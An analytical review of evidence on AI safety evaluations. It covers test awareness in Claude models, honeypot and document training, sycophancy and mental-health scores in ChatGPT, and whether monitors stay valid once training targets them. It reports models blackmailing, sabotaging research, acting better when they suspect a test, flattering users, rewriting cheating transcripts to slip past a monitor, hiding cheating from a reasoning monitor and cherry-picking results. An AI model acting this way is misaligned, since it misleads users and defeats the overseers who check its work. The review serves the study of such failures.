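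Opus 4.5 never trained on honeypots. Anthropic says in the system card that it instead trained the model on requests from users facing dilemmas, as in the difficult advice data. Opus 4.5 also scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests, so those tests could hardly distinguish it from Sonnet 4.5.

This comparison fits the experiments but adds only modest support, because the two models differ in much more than the honeypots. Anthropic also trained Haiku 4.5 on honeypots, yet it had the best overall misalignment score of any Claude model before Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 50 percent better than Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's audit at the time. Evidently, a model trained on honeypots can still improve broadly for other reasons. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence of the honeypots' own effect because they started from the same model and varied the data.

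### OpenAI's test of alignment documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) measured how the effect of midtraining changes as tests become less like the training data. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining on general text and the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. The study compared three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents, such as stories and news articles, in which AIs choose the aligned action. Another was trained on the same number of documents in which AIs choose the misaligned action, and the third skipped midtraining. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which could have hidden the documents' effect.

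The test closest to the training data used the same multiple-choice questions from which the training documents were generated. As expected, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. The differences were smaller on questions based on an AI safety textbook, which were slightly further from the training data.

The researchers then ran seven chat tests, covering behavior such as deception and the sabotage of oversight. On five of them, models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as models trained on misaligned ones. The models trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail test, while those trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. The three versions' average scores did not differ significantly on tasks where the models acted as agents. If OpenAI had tested the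 models only on the questions the documents were based on, training on aligned documents would have looked like a success.

In the chat results, models trained on either set of documents were still at least as well aligned as models trained on neither, and clearly better aligned on two tests. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may have helped more than the choices the fictional AIs made.

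This seems to conflict with Anthropic's success with documents, and the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, while Anthropic cut blackmail from over 60 percent to 25 percent with just over 300 million. But Anthropic's documents explained the principles in its constitution, while OpenAI's described AIs choosing between a good and a bad action. The models and the later training also differed. OpenAI's aligned documents led to better results than its misaligned ones on only a few tests, but these included blackmail, where Anthropic reports its clearest gains from documents. Together, the studies suggest that the effects of training on documents can carry over to situations unlike those in the training data, but that a good score on a test resembling that data doesn't show that they have.

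### Narrow learning or test recognition

So far, the explanation for these gaps has been narrow learning, in which a model behaves well only in situations like those in its training. A rival explanation is that the model has learned to recognize signs of a test and behaves better when they are present. Both explanations account for good scores on a familiar test, but they predict different behavior elsewhere.

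| Situation | If the model learned narrowly | If the model recognizes tests |
|---|---|---|
| A test like the training scenarios | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| An unfamiliar test that looks artificial | May misbehave | Behaves well |
| Real work that resembles the training scenarios | Behaves well | May misbehave |
| A familiar test, with the model's sense of being tested suppressed | Behaves well | May misbehave |

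The second row matters most for measuring safety. A new test can expose narrow learning, but it will miss misbehavior that stops whenever the model detects signs of a test, unless the new test is realistic enough that the model responds as it would in ordinary use.

In about 13 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. An early version did so unprompted 16.6 percent of the time in scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked it to classify situations as tests or real use, it did no better than earlier models. Training therefore seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 more inclined to use an ability that earlier models already had. Anthropic suspects this happened because it expanded its harmlessness training to include behaviors broadly similar to those in some of the tests. It also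 found similar remarks in the training transcripts, including one that began "This is a test of whether I will".

*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, suggests that recognizing an alignment test helps a model work out which behavior will earn a reward. If so, reinforcement learning would favor models that look for signs of a test, even if no one intended it to. The commentary also argues that developers should not train on synthetic honeypots if they use them for evaluation.

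Removing the honeypots did not eliminate the remarks. An early version of Opus 4.5 made fewer of them than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose to a similar level during training. Anthropic's best guess is that teaching the model to think about the motives behind a prompt led it to consider testing as one possible motive. Awareness of being tested can also grow without any training on safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews work on OLMo-3, an open model that made very few such remarks after pretraining. They increased substantially when the model learned from example responses, and again during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

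### What separates the two explanations

Counting a model's remarks about testing can't show whether suspecting a test makes it act more safely. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of chat and robot-control tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, but the more obviously dangerous scenarios may also have been easier both to recognize as tests and to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusal might be the correct behavior, but still carried out the instruction.

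A better experiment changes the model's suspicion that it is being tested while keeping the scenario the same. Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that were associated with testing or fiction. They found some by comparing the activity produced by a sentence about an AI undergoing testing with that produced by a sentence about an AI having a conversation. They then suppressed each pattern while the model worked through a test.

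| Test | Normal rate of remarks about testing | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with suppression | Misaligned actions by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots, much like those in training | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the synthetic honeypots, recognition clearly mattered. Suppressing ten random patterns of the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model. Recognition probably accounted for less than three quarters of the improvement over Sonnet 4. The highest rate implies a share of about three quarters, but the researchers had selected 14 patterns, and most of the results were between 0 and 5 percent. On research sabotage, recognition explains only a small part of the improvement,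 and on financial crimes there is no sign that it explains any.

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 depended more on recognizing tests to behave well. When this recognition was suppressed, it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, although without suppression it mentioned tests less often than the final model did. Over the rest of training, the model therefore became more likely to mention tests but less dependent on suspecting one, so how often a model mentions tests is a poor guide to how much its behavior depends on recognizing them.

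The effects were even weaker in Opus 4.5. Suppressing the patterns associated with recognizing a test did not change how often the model sabotaged research or framed a user for crimes, and it slightly increased blackmail. Misbehavior rose modestly in the broader audits, but it also rose, by less, when random patterns were suppressed. Anthropic cautions that the patterns and tests differed from those in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, but concludes that recognition had noticeably less influence on Opus 4.5. It also stopped using the agentic misalignment tests as its main evidence on such risks because the model so often recognizes them.

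Training on the honeypot scenarios improved results on the honeypot tests but not on the audit, as we would expect if the model had learned something narrow. If the scenarios had mainly taught it to behave well whenever it suspected a test, its audit score should have improved too, at least in the less realistic cases. The advice data improved both scores, which could mean that the model behaves better in general or that it recognizes tests better. The suppression results for Opus 4.5, whose training included this kind of data, favor the first explanation, but they don't rule out the second because suppression reduced the model's remarks about testing without eliminating them.

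Narrow learning can also occur when the model is unlikely to be recognizing a test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user felt bored on a fishing trip, even though neither question looks more like a test than the other.

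In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could look safe on ordinary questions and still misbehave when prompts contained cues related to code. The experiments show that later training can correct a model's behavior in ordinary conversation without correcting it elsewhere. They don't show how often this happens in commercial models, because the researchers deliberately included the harmful examples in the training data.

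Evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed outside Anthropic too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a study of open models in which voicing awareness of a test had only a limited effect on behavior, and another in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert misconduct. It also cites an experiment in which training on documents about test design made models score as safer even though they never mentioned being tested, so a search for such remarks would have missed the effect.

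Silent recognition of a test may become harder to rule out. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Methods that examine internal activity can help, but they may miss the relevant pattern or disturb others. The most direct check would compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use. Anthropic saw no surprising differences between the two when its staff tried early versions of Sonnet 4.5, but situations in which a model could blackmail someone rarely arise in ordinary work.

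### Narrow faults that direct training can fix

Kutasov and colleagues consider training on a test's situations sensible for narrow problems, such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak. If a certain way of disguising a request gets past a model's safeguards, developers can train the model on many requests disguised that way and test it on new ones. The test then covers nearly the whole fault, so a good score is reasonable evidence that they have fixed it, though it is little evidence of how the model handles other jailbreaks. Kutasov and colleagues saw blackmail as one symptom of a much broader failure, so they did not treat it this way.

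The distinction will matter more as training against particular tests gets easier. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked autonomously on ten kinds of alignment failure, training models to do better on public benchmarks for each. It improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. For privacy violations, it targeted three benchmarks, which is better than one because a fix has to work on several sets of cases. But to claim that a model now respects privacy in general, a developer would still need to test it on situations that had not guided the search for a fix.

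## Compliance scores and outcomes in deployed products

When a product behaves worse than its test scores suggested, the cause is hard to identify because companies change many things at once and publish only some of them. OpenAI's account of a ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025 is more useful than most because the company described both what went into training and how it decided to launch.

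### A ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. Training already used other rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

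Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and launched.

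Thumbs ratings supplied one of several rewards in training and were also one of the measures in the A/B test that informed the launch decision, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI did not publish how much weight the ratings carried in either. The A/B test used new conversations, so it could have revealed an update that failed to please people. But if flattering answers earn more thumbs-up than candid ones, training makes them more common, and they then raise the update's score in the A/B test. The other two measures also depend on what users like at the time, so they may have favored flattery too.

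The offline tests did not depend on user approval, but they missed the problem because none of them measured it. Removing thumbs ratings from the A/B test would not have fixed this gap.

The case is good evidence that users can approve of a model whose behavior has become worse for them, but weaker evidence that the thumbs reward was the cause. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. OpenAI also did not say how often expert testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their doubts deserved before the release.

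### OpenAI's scores for conversations with people in distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported large improvements in how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 3 update to GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behavior 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the August 15 version.

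OpenAI defined that behavior in detailed guides, which outside mental health experts reviewed. It used the guides both to teach the model and to track its performance. Language models graded the answers. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), they checked whether an answer contained anything the relevant OpenAI policy disallows. Training and testing therefore shared a definition of good behavior, which makes the 91 percent at least partly a compliance score. OpenAI does not say whether the same grading models also supplied rewards in training.

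The report also includes estimates from real use and ratings by clinicians. The table's first three columns of figures compare the two versions of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the updated version with GPT-4o.

| Area | Automated score on hard cases | Fall in failures that this implies | Estimated fall in failures in real use | Fall in undesired answers, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
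| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The hard cases favor the newer version because OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its existing models handled poorly. Suppose two models each fail on 5 percent of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first would score 0 and the second 95 percent, although they are equally safe. This could explain part of the jump from 27 to 92 percent. The choice of test matters for self-harm too. On the two self-harm tests in the addendum, the August version scored 87 and 81 percent and the October version 93 and 89 percent, so failures fell by a little under half.

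The estimates from real use avoid this problem, but OpenAI judged those conversations by the same guides. Only about 0.05 percent of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and the estimates leave out any conversation that OpenAI's detection misses. The company had also begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models and had expanded access to crisis hotlines, so training may not account for all of the fall.

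The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence that the improvement was more than compliance. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses and found fewer undesired ones in every area. They saw the largest improvement in self-harm, where the automated score rose least. This difference doesn't prove the other two automated scores were inflated, because GPT-4o may have handled conversations in those areas better than the August version of GPT-5.

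OpenAI published only the relative change in the clinicians' ratings, so a 52 percent fall in undesired answers could mean a drop from 40 percent to 19 percent or from 4 percent to 2 percent. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of responses, so some of the remaining failures are matters of opinion. The clinicians also may not have been fully independent of the training. More than 170 contributed to the project, some by writing ideal responses and some by rating models, and OpenAI does not say how much the two groups overlapped. If they were largely the same people, the ratings would have the same weakness as the human check on Safe RLHF.

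### Outside tests of the same chatbot

About two weeks before OpenAI's report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, published a much less favorable result. It had sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, reports that CCDH judged 63 of GPT-5's responses harmful (53 percent) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43 percent). If the responses were independent, two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about 15 percent of the time.

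The models differed far more in how often they encouraged the user to continue the conversation, which GPT-5 did 99 percent of the time and GPT-4o 9 percent. Such encouragement isn't always harmful, since a chatbot might offer to help find a counselor.

CCDH's findings are consistent with OpenAI's scores. CCDH compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while OpenAI used automated scores to compare two versions of GPT-5, so GPT-5 could have started out worse than GPT-4o and then improved. CCDH also published its findings 11 days after the October update, so it may well have tested the version that the update replaced.

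CCDH's explanation for the result is harder to assess. GPT-5 uses safe completion, in which the model gives the most helpful answer it safely can instead of simply refusing. According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), CCDH claims that this approach prevents unsafe answers less effectively than refusal did. Comparing the two models can't establish that, because they differ in many other ways.

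Testers of the updated GPT-5 got some answers with empathetic language and hotline numbers and others with information that suicidal people could use to harm themselves, according to *Has OpenAI really made ChatGPT better for users with mental health problems?*, Briefly's summary of a Guardian article. A model that fails on 9 percent of hard cases would produce both kinds of answer.

Common Sense Media (2025), a group that advocates for sensible use of digital media, partly agreed with OpenAI. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that responses to suicidal thoughts, where companies had concentrated their efforts, had "improved significantly". But the chatbots consistently failed to recognize signs of other conditions, such as eating disorders, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. One would expect this if developers had mainly fixed the harms they measured. However, the chatbots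 also missed signs of psychosis and mania, which OpenAI had specifically worked on, and the finding covers four companies' products together.

### Protections for teenagers in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had just tested ChatGPT with teen accounts, and after the launch it reran the prompts on the same kinds of accounts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, found that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but that other protections failed and some results got worse.

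ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. It also fell below the institute's 95 percent standard on three of five severe harms. OpenAI had promised to notify parents of dangerous conversations, but no alert arrived when the institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. The testers received alerts only on accounts that already had weeks of such conversations.

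According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. The institute says it confirmed that its accounts were in the new teen mode, but parental controls are a separate feature, so this doesn't settle the dispute. Inactive controls could explain the missing alerts, but they are a poor explanation for the missed referrals, which depend on what the chatbot writes. Companies can often reply this way because they update their products faster than outsiders can test them. Meta, for example, told Education Week (2025) that Common Sense Media's earlier test came before important updates.

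A CCDH test published in November 2026 also found problems with the alerts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports harmful answers to 41 percent of prompts from simulated children, and to 82 percent when testers used simple tricks to bypass the safeguards. ChatGPT almost never notified the parents of a child who seemed to be in crisis. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) adds that alerts varied across the four countries in the study. An unfinished rollout is a less likely explanation for this second result, unless CCDH also tested very early.

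Neither group is entirely disinterested. The institute receives money from companies whose products it tests, and Common Sense Media's funders include OpenAI. CCDH says its earlier research is helping Oregon in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The testers raised dangerous subjects on purpose, so the 41 percent is not the rate of harm in ordinary use.

The institute's before-and-after design shows fairly well what changed for a teenager, but not why. OpenAI may have altered the underlying model in the same weeks, and only a parallel test on adult accounts could have separated the effects of that from the effects of changes made for teenagers. The institute also compared ChatGPT with OpenAI's promises, not with a compliance score, so its results can't show whether training had exploited a grader.

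### Test prompts and real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues compared test results with a record of real use for Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. The team ran Ash and several OpenAI models on four published tests, then examined 20,000 conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data.

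SimpleSafetyTests consists of plainly dangerous requests, and GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered all of its self-harm and eating-disorder prompts safely. On ten of CCDH's prompts about self-harm and suicide, they gave harmful answers 12, 44 and 29 percent of the time, respectively. The most likely reason is that SimpleSafetyTests is easier, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on it. The results also don't measure ChatGPT itself, because the team used OpenAI's API and the consumer app may add protections. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both their APIs and their consumer apps to measure that difference.

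In real use, the Ash chatbot can direct a user to crisis services, and a separate classifier monitors the user's messages and displays a banner with the same kind of information. A language-model judge flagged 800 of the 20,000 conversations for possible suicide or self-harm risk. The classifier had already flagged 456 of them, and clinical psychologists reviewed the other 344. They found real risk in 80, and the chatbot itself had provided crisis resources in 77 of those. The other three involved self-harm but not suicide.

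Stamatis and colleagues report three failures in 800 conversations, or 0.38 percent, and call this rate a lower bound because nobody reviewed the conversations that the judge did not flag. The 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. Without those, the rate is at least 0.56 percent.

The paper concludes that tests greatly overstated Ash's failures, but this depends on the test. Ash gave direct answers to 11 percent of one set of questions about suicide. Nearly all of these answers were to questions that clinicians had rated medium risk or lower, and some were to harmless questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate. On CCDH's self-harm prompts, 0.4 percent of Ash's answers were harmful. This is close to the rate in real use, but the match may be a coincidence because the real-use rate counts missing crisis information instead of harmful answers.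 The rate of harmful answers rose to 10 percent when the tester added that the request was for a presentation.

A missing hotline number also doesn't necessarily mean a bad outcome. In one of the three failures, the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had passed after talking to Ash. The study did not systematically follow what happened to users, so it comes closer to measuring harm than the tests do but mostly measures the chatbot's responses.

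### Crash tests on the passenger's side

Cause is easier to see in car safety, where one withheld test was almost a mirror image of the known one. In 2012, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began crashing cars into a barrier that covers only a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened many models in response. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side tests of seven small SUVs, all rated "good" on the driver's side. One performed well enough for "good", three for "acceptable", two for "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, for "poor". The barrier pushed up to 13 inches farther into the RAV4 than it had on the driver's side.

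IIHS also ran an older test, with a wider barrier, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and one other model. Both did well. IIHS says this is because many models sold worldwide must pass that test on the right-hand side in countries that drive on the left, whereas no one else ran the newer test. The RAV4's passenger side was therefore weak in a kind of crash that no one tested there, but not in general. This check covered only two vehicles, but none of the chatbot cases has a comparable one. Some of the difference between the sides has other causes, such as the extra bracing that supports the steering wheel and pedals.

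IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more vehicles quickly, so they had not cheated by doing so. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports a later round in which five of seven small SUVs rated "good".

The older test also shows that designing cars to pass a test can save lives. IIHS's president says in *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* that manufacturers' improvements have made drivers in most vehicles nearly 50 percent less likely to be killed. But when IIHS added a dummy in the back seat, only two of 15 small SUVs protected it well enough for a "good" rating.

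## Building a harm measure that stays independent of training

The passenger-side crash test was informative because manufacturers had not yet designed cars to pass it. AI developers can also keep a test in reserve, but when a model fails it, they have to either discard the model and train another or keep training the same model until it passes. Either way they end up with a model that passes, but the chance that it is safe can be very different depending on which they chose.

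### Selecting with a test and training on it

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training a safe model, and one in ten works. A safety test correctly classifies 90 percent of safe models and 90 percent of unsafe ones. If the developer trains 1,000 models with ideas picked at random, 100 will be safe and 900 unsafe. The test will pass 90 of each, so a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being safe. That chance stays the same however many models fail before the first pass, as long as the developer picks each new idea at random.

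Suppose the developer now also trains the models to pass the test. A small change may be enough to make an unsafe model pass. If training makes only that change, all 1,000 models pass, and a model that passes has a 10 percent chance of being safe, the same as without the test. Some alignment researchers conclude that a detector of misbehavior is useful for choosing among models but loses its value once developers train against it.

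In practice, the picks are rarely independent, because ideas from one team tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, either all of the developer's ideas work (a 10 percent chance) or none do. If the first model passes, it still has a 50 percent chance of being safe. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10 percent chance of being safe, because the first failure is evidence that the ideas are bad. A developer who retrains until a model passes and reports only the pass hides that evidence.

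A model that gets repeated attempts can learn to evade a monitor even without being trained against it. Anthropic tested the monitor it uses to catch cheating during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026. It had the model rewrite transcripts of cheating that the monitor reliably caught. After a single rewrite, detection rates fell by 1 to 60 percent, but the monitor still caught every kind of cheating often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40 percent of the cheats below that level. Anthropic calls the second condition unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor, but that condition is closer than the first to what such training would do.

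### When a safety signal is better used in training

Keeping every good signal out of training has its own cost. Only 18 percent of the models in the example pass, so the developer has to train five or six on average to get one. The 10 percent figure also assumes that training on the test never turns an unsafe model into a safe one. Bayes' rule shows how the two effects combine:

odds of safety after a pass = odds before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

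If one in ten models is safe, and safe models pass a test 90 percent of the time while unsafe ones pass 10 percent of the time, a model selected for passing has even odds of being safe. Training on the test can make safe and unsafe models equally likely to pass, so that a pass is no evidence of safety, but it can also make more models safe. If it makes 60 percent of them safe, a random model from this process is more likely to be safe than one that passed selection. Ordinary safety training often makes models safer to some extent. Safe RLHF made Alpaca's answers much less harmful in the judgment of human evaluators, although its cost model was no longer an independent check.

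The developer can't tell from the test used in training whether the models really improved, which is the argument for training on some signals and reserving others for evaluation. The table assumes two tests, each 90 percent accurate, with unrelated errors.

| Use of the two tests | Models that pass every reserved test | Chance that a passing model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve both | 9% | 90% |
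| Train on one, which makes 60% of models safe, and reserve the other | 58% | 93% |
| Train on one, which leaves 10% of models safe, and reserve the other | 18% | 50% |
| Train on both, which makes 60% of models safe | 100% | 60% |

Training on one test is better than reserving both if it makes more than half of the models safe. It is worse if the models learn only to pass that test.

Researchers disagree about which signals to use in training and which to reserve for measurement. Many want to reserve a model's written reasoning, because current models may find it hard to carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing some of it down. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to cheat on coding tasks without making this obvious in the reasoning. Others are more willing to train against several very different monitors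 at once, because good behavior may be easier to learn than a way to fool them all. They may be right, but confirming it would require a monitor that was left out of training.

A compromise is to train on common faults, such as careless work, and never on signs of deliberate deception. Critics worry that routine product fixes will gradually make the signals needed to detect deception unreliable. Developers can reduce that risk by looking for the cause of a failure and training on different situations, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their advice data, instead of penalizing whatever the detector flagged.

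### How much a second judge adds

Reserving two tests gives a 90 percent chance of safety only if their errors are unrelated. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, every unsafe model that passes the first also passes the second, and the chance stays at 50 percent. Real judges usually share some of their errors. In the Jev experiments, for example, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each confidently passed about half of the harmful responses in Jev's blind spot. If a second test passes half of the unsafe models that the first one missed and 90 percent of the safe ones, the chance of safety rises from 50 to 64 percent.

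Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, describe this overlap by the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. A panel of n judges with an average correlation of ρ carries about as much statistical information as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose between two answers in 300 pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The correlation among the three judges was 0.60, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote matched the dataset's label 68 percent of the time, less than their individual average of 71 percent.

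Using judges from three companies didn't make their errors independent. Three Gemini models from Google had a correlation of only 0.32 on the same pairs. Mixing strong and weak models worked better. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to the six leading ones, the panel's effective size rose from 2.0 to 3.1 judges and its accuracy from 67 to 71 percent.

Some of the correlation may come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right counts as making the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10 percent of the labels on another dataset, and the correlation among ten weaker judges hardly changed. But wrong labels matter more for stronger judges, which make fewer mistakes of their own. Labelers on the related BeaverTails project also often disagreed about harmlessness.

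Unanimous agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Better weighting of the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost because the judges were not independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

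Both studies measured correlation on answers that no one had optimized against the judges. Training against one judge could increase the overlap in what the judges miss, because the harmful answers that remain are the ones that judge fails to catch. A developer could measure this by training a spare model against one judge and then counting how many of the remaining harmful answers each of the other judges catches.

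### How a held-out test wears out

A test can lose its independence through use. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this in *The reusable holdout* (2015) with simulated data whose labels were random, so no classifier could really be right more than half the time. When an analyst repeatedly used the held-out data to choose which variables to keep, the resulting classifier seemed to be right more than 60 percent of the time on those data.

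Their remedy puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. If the training result and the held-out result are close, the program returns only the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The analyst can then reuse the held-out data for many more questions, though not indefinitely, because each large difference uses up part of a fixed budget.

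This protects against the part of the overstatement that comes from sampling, C − Ĉ, but not against a judge's blind spots. It works best when the two results estimate the same thing. If the held-out side used a different judge, the results might differ nearly every time, which would quickly exhaust the budget.

Automated research can make a test lose its independence much faster than human research does. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude submitted more than 150 attempts at reducing deception in a small model and closed 82 percent of the gap to a perfect score. By then, the target benchmarks had guided so many choices that they were no longer held-out measures. The researchers therefore tested the best methods on benchmarks that Claude had never seen, where the methods still worked. They also had to guard against cheating, since Claude can extract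 test labels from a remote server or cherry-pick results. A monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

Publishing a test can also ruin it, because its questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data. Anthropic screens public test sets out of its training data by searching for canary strings, unique markers that test makers put in their files. This catches exact copies but could miss a paraphrase or a copy without the marker.

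In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) publish 37,660 answers to risky Chinese-language questions, along with safety labels and the verdicts of seven judges. They withhold the templates they used to disguise harmful requests. Outsiders can recheck the results, and the researchers can still write new questions, but anyone can now train a model or a judge on the published ones.

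### Accidental training on Claude's reasoning

Developers can also train on a reserved signal by mistake. A model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, can reveal an intention to cheat. If rewards depend on that text, training may teach the model to keep the intention but stop writing it down. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on this text.

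A few months later, in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error was confined to computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks, but it also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic isn't sure how much the error changed the final model, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning in ways that its written reasoning doesn't show.

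*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that this was at least the second such error. An earlier one had exposed less than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, near the end of its training. Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. A sample of that size would include at least one exposed episode more than 99.9 percent of the time. For the smaller error, the chance would have been under 1 percent.

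Redwood also suggests an automatic check that could cover far more episodes. A program would change only the reasoning text in an episode and recompute the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning has leaked into training.

Exposure doesn't prove that the text affected the rewards. In the comments on Redwood's article, one reader argued that rewards for tasks like these depend on whether the model completed the task, not on what it was thinking. Another replied that a model grading the episode could easily penalize a stated plan to cheat. A third reported that exposure was far lower for Claude Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7, where it occurred in 7.8 percent of episodes. That reader also reported no significant effect on how stealthily the newer model behaved in a sabotage test. This suggests that exposure has a small effect, although the two models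 may differ in other relevant ways.

Anthropic concludes that there is a low risk that its alignment tests have become misleading in this way. Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on reading the model's reasoning, and praises the disclosure.

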